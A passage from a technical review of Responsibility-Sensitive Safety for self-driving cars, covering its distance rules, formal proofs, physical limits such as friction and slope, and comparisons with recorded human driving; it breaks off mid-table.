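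The same test separates a reckless cut-in from an ordinary lane change. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 metres per second in adjacent lanes, one 40 metres ahead of the other. That is less than the required longitudinal distance of 83 metres, so only the lateral distance keeps them safe. If the leading car starts to change lanes, it must stop moving sideways as soon as the lateral distance becomes unsafe. The car behind has stayed in its lane and is not at fault. If the leading car is 90 metres ahead when it changes lanes, no danger arises, and the car behind must keep a safe distance from then on.

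The required braking does not have to be abrupt. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a version of RSS for human drivers, in which a driver-assistance system intervenes early and mildly. This version replaces the robotic braking profile in the original formula with a different one and changes the safe distance to match. It still guarantees no collisions, provided that everyone complies.

### Why the rear car does not hit the front car

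The proof uses induction, as the robot proofs do with their loop invariant. At each step, the rear car may choose any acceleration that will leave it at a safe distance at the next step, even if the front car brakes at its limit in the meantime. If no acceleration does this, the rear car must brake.

If the car starts at a safe distance, its distance stays safe for as long as it finds a permissible acceleration, because an acceleration is permissible only if it keeps the distance safe. If at some point the car finds none, it has been braking since the last step at which it found one, and the distance was safe right after that step. By definition, braking from a safe distance prevents a collision, so the cars do not collide.

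Each check covers just one step. The car does not have to consider what might happen ten minutes later, because it can always fall back on braking. It can therefore check every action a planner proposes, including those of the learned planner in the second half of the 2017 paper.

For lane changes, the argument must cover lateral as well as longitudinal distance. Two cars collide only if they overlap both along the lane and across it. Just before the danger threshold, at least one of the two distances was safe. If the longitudinal distance was safe, proper braking keeps the cars apart lengthwise. If the lateral distance was safe, both cars stop moving sideways before they touch.

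Preventing a lateral collision requires both cars to cooperate, because one car can drift into another that is driving perfectly straight. In contrast, the rear car can prevent a rear-end collision by itself, provided that the front car brakes no harder than its limit.

### Several cars at once

A car in traffic has several neighbours, and the correct response to one might endanger another. For example, if the cars on both sides drift towards the car in the middle, a rule to steer away from any car that comes too close would require the middle car to steer left and right at once.

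Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by defining the proper response relative to the lane rather than the other vehicle. The car in the middle must not move sideways toward either neighbour, so it can satisfy both requirements by driving straight. Lengthwise, it may have to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more for the car in front, but it must not exceed 8 because the car behind relies on that limit. Any rate in between satisfies both. The car can therefore check every other road user separately and obey all the resulting restrictions together, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

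In the paper, a car's obligation ends once it has stopped moving sideways toward the other car. Mobileye's 2019 explanation instead describes a car that first stops its sideways movement and then moves away until the lateral distance is safe again. For a car with an intruder on each side, this would bring back the conflict, because moving away from one intruder means moving toward the other.

### When someone else breaks the rules

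Under the rules described so far, a car could carry on when a car from the next lane cuts in recklessly, since the other car is at fault. The rule about avoidable crashes addresses this. Mobileye has the car brake whenever its following distance is too short, whoever caused that, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

Braking is sometimes not enough to avoid a collision. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower now has too little room to stop before reaching that vehicle. If the next lane is free, the follower must swerve too, and it fails to respond properly if it could do so safely but does not. If another car blocks that lane, a collision may be unavoidable.

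In 2019, Mobileye limited the duty to avoid a collision to manoeuvres that are both safe and legal. Its current wording requires the car to veer into the next lane even if this breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders, as long as it does not cause another collision. The proofs do not depend on either version, because they never assume that an evasive manoeuvre succeeds.

Others have tried to build more tolerance for mistakes into the distances themselves. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a motion-planning study, describes one such extension, RSS+, and warns that it can make a car overcautious.

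### Right of way

Measuring everything relative to a lane causes a problem at junctions. Relative to the main road's lane, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at full speed toward a car on the main road, so the car on the main road would have to slow down for everyone who approaches a stop sign.

RSS therefore accounts for the two routes and which has priority. The distance between the cars is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route. With the values used above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second on the side road can do this if it is at least 22 metres from the main road. It must brake when it reaches that point, and the car on the main road may drive normally. The distance is also safe if one car is ahead of the other by a safe following distance, or if the two cannot reach the crossing point at the same time, whatever they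 do within their limits. If another car's route is uncertain, the car checks all the possible routes.

The slogan "right of way is given, not taken" means that a green light gives a route priority but does not permit a driver to hit anyone. In the paper's example, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red, and a second car approaches on green. At 50 kilometres per hour, the second car needs about 37 metres to respond and stop, and if it has that much room, it must stop.

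The same definitions apply where there are routes but no lanes, such as the roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. For parking lots, which have neither, the paper assumes that a car with steady steering and speed moves roughly in a circle, and that drivers change the curve only gradually. These assumptions keep the set of paths a braking car might take small enough to compare with another car's.

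### Pedestrians

In the first version of the paper, a car was to blame for every collision with a pedestrian unless the car was standing still, the pedestrian ran into its side while it was barely moving sideways, or the pedestrian had moved faster than an assumed top speed. This rule was close to passive safety for robots. Later versions treat pedestrians much like cars, with their own routes, priorities and limits. For example, pedestrians have priority on a residential street, while cars have priority on a fast road with a sidewalk.

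In one of the paper's three examples, a pedestrian stands on a residential road. The paper assumes that she has a response time of half a second and speeds up and slows down at 2 metres per second squared. If she starts to walk, she covers 25 centimetres during the response time and another 25 while stopping. A car must therefore be able to respond and stop before coming within 50 centimetres of her.

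The ball is small because RSS assumes that the pedestrian notices the danger within half a second and halts, whereas the robot proofs allow for a person who keeps walking until the robot has stopped. By itself, the condition would also let a car pass 60 centimetres to the side of the pedestrian at any speed.

The next pedestrian faces a red light at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the sidewalk, so it does not have to slow down. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, again about 37 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, it must brake and let her cross. If she steps out when the car is closer and it hits her, the car is not responsible.

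The last example is a pedestrian who runs along a residential road at 10 kilometres per hour, or 2.8 metres per second. The paper uses the same values as for the standing pedestrian, which give a safe distance of about 5 metres, because she covers 1.6 metres during the response time and 3.6 metres while stopping. The paper instead gives roughly 15 metres. The mistake may have come from forgetting to divide the last term of the formula by twice the braking rate, which gives a little over 15 metres. A later revision changes much of the surrounding material but repeats the figure.

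The error makes the rule look stricter than it is. The rule allows a car to enter the path of a runner who is 6 metres away, and if she fails to stop, the collision is her responsibility. The printed number implies that the car must stay out of her path whenever she is less than 15 metres away.

*eRSS-RAMP* mentions a later application of RSS to pedestrians that evaluated only the distance along the road.

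### What the car cannot see

A car leaving a parking lot often cannot see the street until it has partly entered it. If it had to allow for hidden vehicles travelling at any speed, it could never leave. RSS therefore assumes a top speed for hidden road users. On a street with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour, the paper suggests a maximum of 60. With the values used earlier, a driver at 60 needs about 50 metres to respond and stop, so the emerging car must creep forward until it can see that far. If it assumed that everyone obeys the limit, 17 metres would be enough.

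The vehicle that the ego vehicle is following can also hide a stationary car directly in front of it. To allow for that, the ego vehicle would have to keep its full stopping distance, which is 139 metres in the example at 30 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that even a car that responds instantly and brakes at 10 metres per second squared would need 45 metres, and they point out that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of them.

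Children behind parked cars were the hardest case for the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety paper, and its answer changed between versions. One version considers a child who runs after a ball at 10 kilometres per hour and becomes visible only when the car is 30 centimetres away. To be sure of stopping in time, the car would have to drive slower than 1 metre per second, even 5 metres from the parked cars. This argument uses the mistaken 15 metres, but 5 metres would lead to the same conclusion. The paper rejects such driving as too defensive.

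They replaced it with a rule about relative speed. The car is not responsible if it brakes properly from the moment it can see the child, and if its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. It can guarantee this by driving no faster than

v = a_min,brake·(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/a_min,brake)),

where x is its sideways distance from the hiding place. With braking of 4 metres per second squared and a response time of half a second, this comes to about 5 kilometres per hour at a distance of 1 metre, and 9 at a distance of 2 metres. Few drivers pass a row of parked cars that slowly.

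A later version removes the restriction. The car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into the road, just as it may assume that a hidden vehicle will not suddenly change lanes. The assumed limits can depend on the place. In 2019 Mobileye wrote that pedestrians can be expected to step out suddenly near a school but not on a main road. The protection of the child behind the parked car therefore depends almost entirely on the limit that an engineer or regulator sets for that street.

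### Responsibility and what the theorems state

In the first version of the paper, blame depended on the situation at the moment the distance became unsafe. The rear car was to blame unless a car had just cut in. After an unsafe cut-in, both cars were to blame, except that a car was excused if it was clearly closer to the centre of its lane than the other and was moving sideways no faster. In later versions, blame depends on what each driver does from the danger threshold onward. Any driver who fails to give the proper response is responsible, so both drivers can be.

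The theorem for traffic as a whole is that no collisions occur if every road user always responds properly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this a driving utopia and considers it unrealistic, but finds RSS useful for deciding who was responsible for an accident.

For a single ego vehicle among people who may break the rules, the guarantee is weaker. The vehicle may be involved in collisions, but it will not be responsible for any of them. This is true by definition, because RSS holds a road user responsible only for failing to respond properly. A mathematical proof is needed to show that when two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken a rule.

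RSS treats exceeding a limit as breaking a rule, even for a good reason. Suppose the front car in the example at 30 metres per second brakes at 10 metres per second squared to avoid a child. It stops in 11 metres less than the rules assume. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, as the rules permit, it hits the front car at about 9.5 metres per second (34 kilometres per hour), and RSS holds the front driver responsible.

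Nobody may be responsible for a collision with a hidden road user, such as when a driver swerves around a stationary vehicle and the car behind, which could not see it, hits it. The car behind was allowed to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance. That driver was not, but took no part in the crash. The first version of the paper argued that someone is to blame for every accident, so accidents would disappear if everyone avoided blame. The later version needs a separate proof that there will still be no collisions if everyone follows the rules.

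Like the others, that proof was done by hand. It is an induction on the distance between two road users. Two road users ten centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart cannot, a third is between them, closer to each than they are to one another, and responds properly to both. The proof concludes from this that the two also behave as if they could see each other. The published argument considers only views blocked by another road user. When a building or a fence blocks the view, the result depends on the assumed top speeds.

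## Independent checks of the RSS proofs and of their physical premises

The original hand-written proofs of RSS assume a few numbers for how cars brake, accelerate and respond. Logicians have since redone some of the proofs in formal languages and largely confirmed them. Engineers have studied whether a car on a real road could know those numbers, and their findings are less favourable.

### The following distance in a theorem prover

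In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, the prover that also checked the robot proofs, to model two cars in one lane. In each round, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits if the gap is at least the RSS safe distance. Otherwise, they must give the proper response. Both then move for up to ρ seconds. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the cars never collide if all parameters are positive and a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake.

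The loop invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would stop behind the front car's stopping point even if the rear car braked as gently as permitted and the front car braked as hard as it could. This rules out a collision during braking as well as at the end, because if the cars touched while the rear car was moving faster, its stopping point would already be beyond the front car's. A second theorem covers two cars driving toward each other.

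Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible for the given limits and required response. If the cars start even slightly closer together, they can collide when the rear car first accelerates and the front car brakes as hard as the limits allow.

Their proofs do not cover lateral distance, which they left for future work. A car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping in between, so the argument for longitudinal distance does not apply. The theorems therefore cover cars that share a lane, but not a cut-in.

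The printed article contains slips. For instance, its safe-distance formula leaves out the factor of response time squared in the acceleration term. With an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, this makes the distance 1.1 metres too long at a response time of half a second and 4.5 metres too short at two seconds. Neither theorem would hold for that formula, so the formula in the prover was presumably correct.

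To test particular controllers, Strauss and Mitsch replaced the choices the model leaves open with specific ones, such as always accelerating at the maximum, and proved that the model permits them. They translated the result into Python using rules they had also proved correct, so a collision in the Python simulation corresponds to a collision in the model. However, the proofs of these rules treat Python's rounded numbers as exact.

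The counterexample Strauss and Mitsch report came from a deliberately faulty controller and does not reveal an error in RSS. The rear car kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and ran into the front car. A ModelPlex monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking immediately would have prevented the collision. If the model were wrong, the cars could collide without any earlier alarm. Strauss and Mitsch explain how to look for such cases but report none.

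### A separate rule for every scenario

Hasuo set out what it takes to extend RSS to driving scenarios other than following another car. Each scenario needs a condition and a response that is guaranteed to work when the condition holds. The response must also respect the five RSS principles, because other road users rely on this. For the following distance, he proves that no collision occurs, but he can only argue informally that the response respects the principles, because they have no exact definition.

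A car with several rules is safe if, at every moment, some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition held. The rules must therefore cover every scenario the car may meet, and each needs its own derivation and proof. Hasuo calls the number of scenarios huge, but he points out that a proved rule stays proved and that a shield with an incomplete set of rules still protects the car in the scenarios they cover.

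Later work builds long scenarios out of short ones. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic called dFHL, in which each statement consists of a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a condition that holds at the end, and a condition that holds throughout, such as the absence of collisions. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition that the next one requires, their proofs can be combined.

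The main example is a car that has to pull over and stop at a given place on the shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that avoiding collisions is necessary here but does not get the car to its goal. The derivation therefore works backward from the stop, first finding the situations from which the car can still stop at the target, then making it the goal of the last lane change to reach one of them, and so on back to the start. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the approach to junctions.

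The proofs take little computing time, but people still have to find the invariants and guide the prover, and sometimes they have to redo that work. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which deals with a neural network that controls a car with another car ahead or behind, the longest of six proofs took 21 seconds. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) needed earlier KeYmaera X proofs about a ground robot, but those proofs relied on commands that recent releases no longer offer, so the researchers had to prove the same theorems again from scratch.

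### Obligations and permissions

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) examined the wording of the RSS rules without analyzing speeds and distances. They used a deontic logic, which distinguishes what a car will do, what it can do, what it ensures and what it ought to do. An ordinary logic of necessity is unsuitable because in it whatever is necessary also happens, while drivers sometimes fail to do what they ought to.

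Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express most of the rules as obligations, but one as a permission not to drive defensively. Under RSS, a car changing lanes need not wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. Because this is a permission, a car that waits anyway breaks no rule.

The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" was harder to translate. One version forbids every car to proceed unless all the others have given way. But a car sliding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so under the logic it then has a duty to make everyone else give way. They therefore wrote that a car must not proceed unless it has the right of way. They also added a duty for the group as a whole to let someone go, since traffic would otherwise stand still. They considered the rules about limited visibility and avoidable crashes too vague to formalise.

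Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly criticize RSS for making a car responsible only for its own crashes. They derive that RSS allows a car to facilitate a crash between other people. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason might cause the driver behind to do the same, until a third driver hits the second.

The formal derivation is weaker than the example, because in its logic a car "sees to it" that something happens only if its action guarantees the outcome whatever others do. Repeated braking does not guarantee a crash, since the third driver could have kept a safe distance. Still, the distance calculations in RSS do not rule out needless braking that makes crashes behind the car more likely.

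### Slope, grip and brakes

The proofs treat a_min,brake and a_max,brake as fixed numbers, but both depend on the vehicles and the road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) analyzed the physics in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study paid for by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and employed Weast.

They began with a flaw in the distance formula, which can miss a collision during braking if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both cars are driving at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), and the rear car can brake at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) but the front car at no more than 0.3 g. The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, while their corrected formula gives 1.4 metres.

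The error grows when the rear car is also faster. If it approaches at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the front car drives at 20 and brakes at no more than 3, the original formula gives about 11 metres, but the cars need about 23. (This assumes a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared.)

The gap does not affect the proofs by Hasuo or by Strauss and Mitsch, which both assume that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. It would matter to an engineer who fits these values to the actual vehicles, such as a car with good brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry.

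Koopman and colleagues then considered slope. On a downhill road, the car presses less firmly on the surface and gravity pulls it forward. If μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and θ the angle of the slope, the car can slow down at a rate of at most

g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ).

With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, as on a slippery road, a car can brake at 2.9 metres per second squared on the flat but 2.0 on a 10 per cent descent. Its braking distance from 25 metres per second is 106 metres on the flat and 160 metres on the descent. With μ at 0.1, the car cannot slow down on that descent.

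Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres need part of their grip to turn the car. If tyres and road allow 6 metres per second squared in total and a bend takes up 5, only 3.3 remain for braking, less than the 4 that the RSS examples at 30 metres per second require of the rear car.

The ego vehicle can estimate some of these values only roughly. Its brakes may be overheated or wet, and its tyres cold or worn. It has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. An average value for the road surface is of little help, because after snowfall the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, brakes on ice.

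### Why one worst case does not work

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for many combinations of braking rates. The table gives some of these distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g.

| Front car brakes at no more than | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05 g or more | 0.1 g or more | 0.3 g or more | 0.6 g or more | 1 g or more |
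|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621 m | 264 m | 26 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 g | 695 m | 338 m | 100 m | 41 m | 17 m |
| No limit | 727 m | 370 m | 132 m | 72 m | 49 m |

A single set of values that is safe in all these conditions would require a gap of 727 metres at all times, which is 29 seconds of driving. On a dry road where both cars have good grip, 41 metres might be enough. Other drivers would not tolerate a car that left a 727-metre gap in summer, and on a motorway they would keep moving into it.

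Even a distance of 727 metres would not be safe in every case. In one of their examples, the front car slides down an icy road into a valley, up the other side, and then backward down again. The ego vehicle, which had left a large gap, slides down the same road, and the two collide at the bottom.

The study therefore proposes dividing the conditions for which a vehicle is designed, its operational design domain (ODD), into many smaller sets called micro-ODDs. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover hills with patches of ice. Each micro-ODD has its own bounds, and RSS provides a proof that holds within them. Software estimates which micro-ODD applies and switches between them. A developer could start with a vehicle that drives below 20 kilometres per hour in most conditions, and add micro-ODDs with higher speeds as engineers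 validate them.

The choice of set can also depend on what is likely to happen. Next to a row of parked cars, the software could assume that the risk of a child running out is low at night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball rolls into the street.

Under this scheme, the proof is valid only while the software has chosen the right set. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the separation of proof from probability as an advantage. The scheme is weakest when the software has to switch sets. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at 41 metres on a dry road when its software detects that it can now brake at only 0.1 g. According to the table, it needs 338 metres if the front car still has good grip, and no manoeuvre can create that gap at once. The software must therefore switch before the car reaches the ice, for example when a bridge lies ahead in near-freezing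 weather. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) includes friction in its formulas and uses a model that interprets images and text to adapt the envelope to the car's surroundings. For lane keeping, it calculates how far a car could drift sideways before it stops drifting, given the grip left after braking. A car that uses all its grip to brake has none left to correct a drift. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the system estimates friction.

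### Steering as an alternative to braking

A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Steering's advantage over braking grows with speed, because moving sideways takes about the same time at any speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared takes 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second covers 42 metres. Braking to a stop with the same deceleration takes 225 metres.

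De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, added swerving to RSS. They replaced the moving points that represent cars in RSS with a simple model of a front-steered car, and included the extra room a car takes up as it turns. In their calculations, the required following distance falls by up to 42 per cent. If the rear car brakes at 2, 3 or 4 metres per second squared, swerving shortens the distance at speeds above 8.1, 11.4 or 14.6 metres per second respectively. Below these speeds, the car can keep the ordinary RSS distance.

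The new distance must also work when the front car swerves, because the ego vehicle may then face the car two places ahead, which was already braking. De Iaco and colleagues include that car in the formula and double the response time, since the reaction has to pass through two vehicles. Their proof for a whole line of cars is a sketch done by hand, and the printed formula lists one of the required distances twice and omits another. A theorem prover would probably have exposed this error.

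Swerving requires a free lane or shoulder next to the car. Another car may draw alongside at any time, and a follower at the shorter distance then has no room to swerve and is too close to rely on braking until it has dropped back. The proof also assumes that a swerving car does not brake at the same time and never returns to its old lane.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic situations for testing, notes that braking and steering together may prevent a collision that braking alone cannot. It therefore uses a version of the RSS distances based on physical limits to sort these situations by whether a car could still escape.

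Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, compare RSS with other definitions of an unsafe state by treating each as a version of the same game. They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate how close two cars will come to a collision within a given time if each behaves as assumed. The definitions differ mainly in their assumptions about the two cars.

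| Definition | A state is unsafe if a collision follows when |
|---|---|
| Worst-case game | the other car tries to cause it and the ego vehicle does everything physically possible to avoid it |
| Forward reachable sets | the two cars make some physically possible combination of movements |
| Safety Force Field, from the chip maker Nvidia | the two cars carry out some combination of their stopping procedures |
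| RSS | both cars brake at fixed rates |
| Constant motion | both cars keep their speed and steering |

Once both braking rates are fixed, neither car has any choices left, so the game in RSS reduces to a calculation. The safe distance that Strauss and Mitsch proved optimal is therefore optimal only for a car that has no way to avoid a collision except braking.

Leung and colleagues, who worked at Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley, do not say which definition is best. They suggest expressing responsibility through the limits that the calculation places on each car. In their merging example, the car already in the lane has less freedom to steer and accelerate, while the merging car keeps full control but has a lower top speed. These limits enlarge the unsafe region in some places and shrink it in others. They chose the limits by hand and propose learning them from driving data,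 which is the subject of *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022).

### What a regulator could settle

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the values in the formulas. This makes sense for the front car's braking limit, because the ego vehicle cannot measure how hard another car can brake, so someone has to decide how much braking a following driver must allow for. The same applies to the assumed top speed of hidden vehicles.

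A regulator could also prescribe different values for dry, wet and icy roads, much as Koopman and colleagues suggest, and require that a_min,brake be smaller than a_max,brake, which would avoid the gap in the distance formula. But regulation cannot ensure that worn brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared or that a car recognises an icy bend ahead, so the manufacturer has to show that the car detects worn brakes and ice in time.

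Allowing cars to swerve would require a new rule as well as new values. De Iaco and colleagues' proof that their shorter distance is safe assumes that every vehicle on the road keeps it. Addressing needless braking that leads to a crash between two other cars would also require a new rule.

Even when regulators choose the limits, such as those that the IEEE 2846 standard addresses, they need to know how people drive, because drivers may not keep to those limits.

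## Recordings of people compared with the assumed bounds

Recordings of ordinary traffic, which researchers call naturalistic data, can show whether people stay within the behaviour bounds that the proofs assume. They can also show whether people keep the distances that RSS requires. If people do not keep these distances, the proof still holds, but a car that obeys RSS will drive differently from the traffic around it.

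### How hard the car in front brakes

The RSS examples so far assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that such a value reflects a driver's expectation that the car ahead will brake like a car driven by a human, not like a race car. Intel's open-source RSS library gives a value for each parameter, but its *Parameter Discussion* describes these values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

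In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) analysed 63 hours of driving to find out how hard vehicles ahead brake. Twenty experienced drivers took turns driving a car with three radars and a camera on a 50-kilometre route of urban roads, rural roads and highways. A vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or about 21 times an hour. The researchers estimated the braking rates that such vehicles exceed only once in 10 hours and once in 100 hours. They made each estimate twice, with a curve fitted to all the events and with one fitted to the hardest tenth.

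| Method | Exceeded once in 10 hours | Exceeded once in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to all events | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Curve fitted to the hardest tenth | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

All four values are well below 8. They are averages over a whole braking manoeuvre, so the peaks were higher, but the stopping distance in the RSS formula depends on the average. At this level of rarity, the assumption about the front car holds by a wide margin. Replacing 8 with 5.4 could shorten the following distance at 30 metres per second from 83 metres to 56.

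But braking harder than these values happens about once in 100 hours, so a fleet that drives a million hours would meet it about 10,000 times. The 100-hour estimates are also extrapolated from 63 hours of data, and the two methods give results that differ by 2 metres per second squared. De Gelder and Op den Camp developed their method for a United Nations rule under which automated lane-keeping systems must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. With their method, a regulator can calculate a limit once it has decided how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable.

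*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes a simpler approach and uses the highest value found in almost three hours of drone recordings as the bound. The recordings come from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than 2.0 metres per second squared.

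A car that relied on this bound would follow too closely to be safe. At 50 kilometres per hour, with the other values as before, the distance formula would require a gap of only about 2 metres, even with Koopman and colleagues' correction. If the car in front braked at 8 metres per second squared, the gap would need to be 25 metres. The highest recorded value also depends on how long the drone stays in the air. If traffic conditions do not change, a second recording with the same number of cases has an even chance of containing harder braking than any in the first.

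*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) states that emergency stops reach at least 7 metres per second squared even on wet roads, and takes 10 as the most that friction allows. Drivers who never braked harder than 2 on the campus could therefore have braked several times as hard. A safe bound on the front car's braking has to come from what brakes and tyres can do, because the recordings only show how seldom drivers use that capacity.

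### Following distances and cut-ins

RSS also assumes that nobody moves into a gap that is too short. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, measured how often drivers do. They used American camera recordings from June 2005 of 2,442 vehicles in 30 minutes on a boulevard and 6,101 vehicles in 45 minutes on a motorway.

Althoff and Lösch used a simpler safe distance than the one in RSS. They assumed that both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared and that the rear car keeps its speed until it reacts. If both cars drive at the same speed, the rear car therefore needs only the distance it covers before reacting. They allowed a reaction time of 2 seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for an automated car that drives exactly as the human did. The table gives the share of gaps that were too short, leaving out gaps of more than five times the safe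 distance.

| | Boulevard, 2 s | Boulevard, 0.3 s | Motorway, 2 s | Motorway, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 52% | 3% | 61% | 1% |
| Gap just before another vehicle moved in | 24% | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| Gap behind the vehicle that moved in | 48% | 11% | 79% | 14% |

The last row shows that drivers often break the assumption about cutting in. On the motorway, one lane change in seven left too little room even for a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes as hard as the car in front. Some drivers moved into gaps that were already too short, which Althoff and Lösch found "quite astonishing". An automated car therefore cannot prevent such cut-ins by staying close to the car ahead. After one happens, the proof cannot rule out a collision until the automated car has braked enough to restore the safe distance.

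De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded 297 cut-ins, or almost five an hour. According to their fitted curve, about once in 10 hours a vehicle cuts in less than 3.1 metres ahead or at less than 70 per cent of the ego vehicle's speed. For events that happen once in 100 hours, the limits fall to 0.9 metres and 10 per cent. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a vehicle cuts in 3.1 metres ahead at 21 metres per second, they will collide in about a third of a second unless one of them changes speed. That is less than the response time in the RSS examples.

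The first row of the table covers the gaps that drivers kept. More than half were too short to be safe for a human driver, but very few were too short for an automated one. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with the traffic.

Althoff and Lösch's conclusion depends on the automated car braking at 8 metres per second squared. In the RSS examples, the rear car may accelerate before it reacts and then only has to brake at 4. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, Althoff and Lösch require a gap of 4.5 metres for the automated car and 30 metres for a human driver. RSS requires 28 metres, so an RSS car with these values would have to leave much more room than many of the drivers in the recordings did.

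Newer data are similar. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) checked more than 14 million data points against a traffic rule on safe distance, using recordings from Waymo, which operates automated cars. Just over half of the drivers obeyed the rule strictly. Most of the others fell only a little short, and hardly any scored below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means full compliance. Some of the worst scores came from data errors in which two vehicles appeared to overlap.

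Short gaps can be unsafe even when many drivers keep them. UDV, the German insurers' accident research organisation, began its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because accidents caused by insufficient distance were increasing.

The people in the 2005 American recordings were not reacting to automated cars either. There is some evidence that drivers leave automated vehicles a larger gap at high speed. Other drivers might learn that they can easily cut in front of a car that always makes room.

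### Why one study found few violations

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, concluded that human drivers rarely violate RSS, provided they react fast. Intel supported the work with a gift.

Researchers wrote the proper responses as rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. A program checked 29 recorded highway scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners, against these rules. About 5.9 per cent of the monitored trajectories violated them.

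This figure is low even though the required distances were not lenient. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assumed a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 5.5 metres per second squared, and braking of at least 4 by the rear car and at most 10 by the front car. At 15 metres per second, these values require a gap of 36 metres, which is more than Althoff and Lösch required of human drivers.

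The main difference is in what they counted. Their published averages suggest that the percentage refers to pairs of cars. On average, a scenario contained 48 cars and each car had 8.8 neighbours to monitor, which makes about 12,250 pairs across all scenarios. The 722 violations are 5.9 per cent of those pairs, but there was roughly one violation for every two cars.

A violation was also counted only if two cars went from a safe state to an unsafe one and one of them then responded wrongly. Cars that were already too close when the recording began did not meet the first condition. The trajectories lasted only 6.8 seconds on average, so this probably excluded many drivers. When Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a rule for cars that start too close, the share of violations rose to 12.3 per cent.

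Only 10 of the 722 violations came from a front car that braked harder than its limit of 10 metres per second squared. In 194 cases the rear car failed to brake at 4 or more, so drivers broke the minimum for rear-car braking much more often than the maximum for front-car braking.

Most of the rest, 449 cases, came from sideways accelerations above 3 metres per second squared, which is an abrupt swerve. Measurement error may explain many of these cases. If a program calculates acceleration from positions recorded every tenth of a second, an error of 1.5 centimetres in a single position is enough to produce an apparent acceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

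Hekmatnejad and colleagues then changed the parameters and recounted the violations in one busy scenario. They changed the sideways limits in the same proportions as the limits along the lane, which the table shows.

| Assumed limits (m/s²) | Response time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
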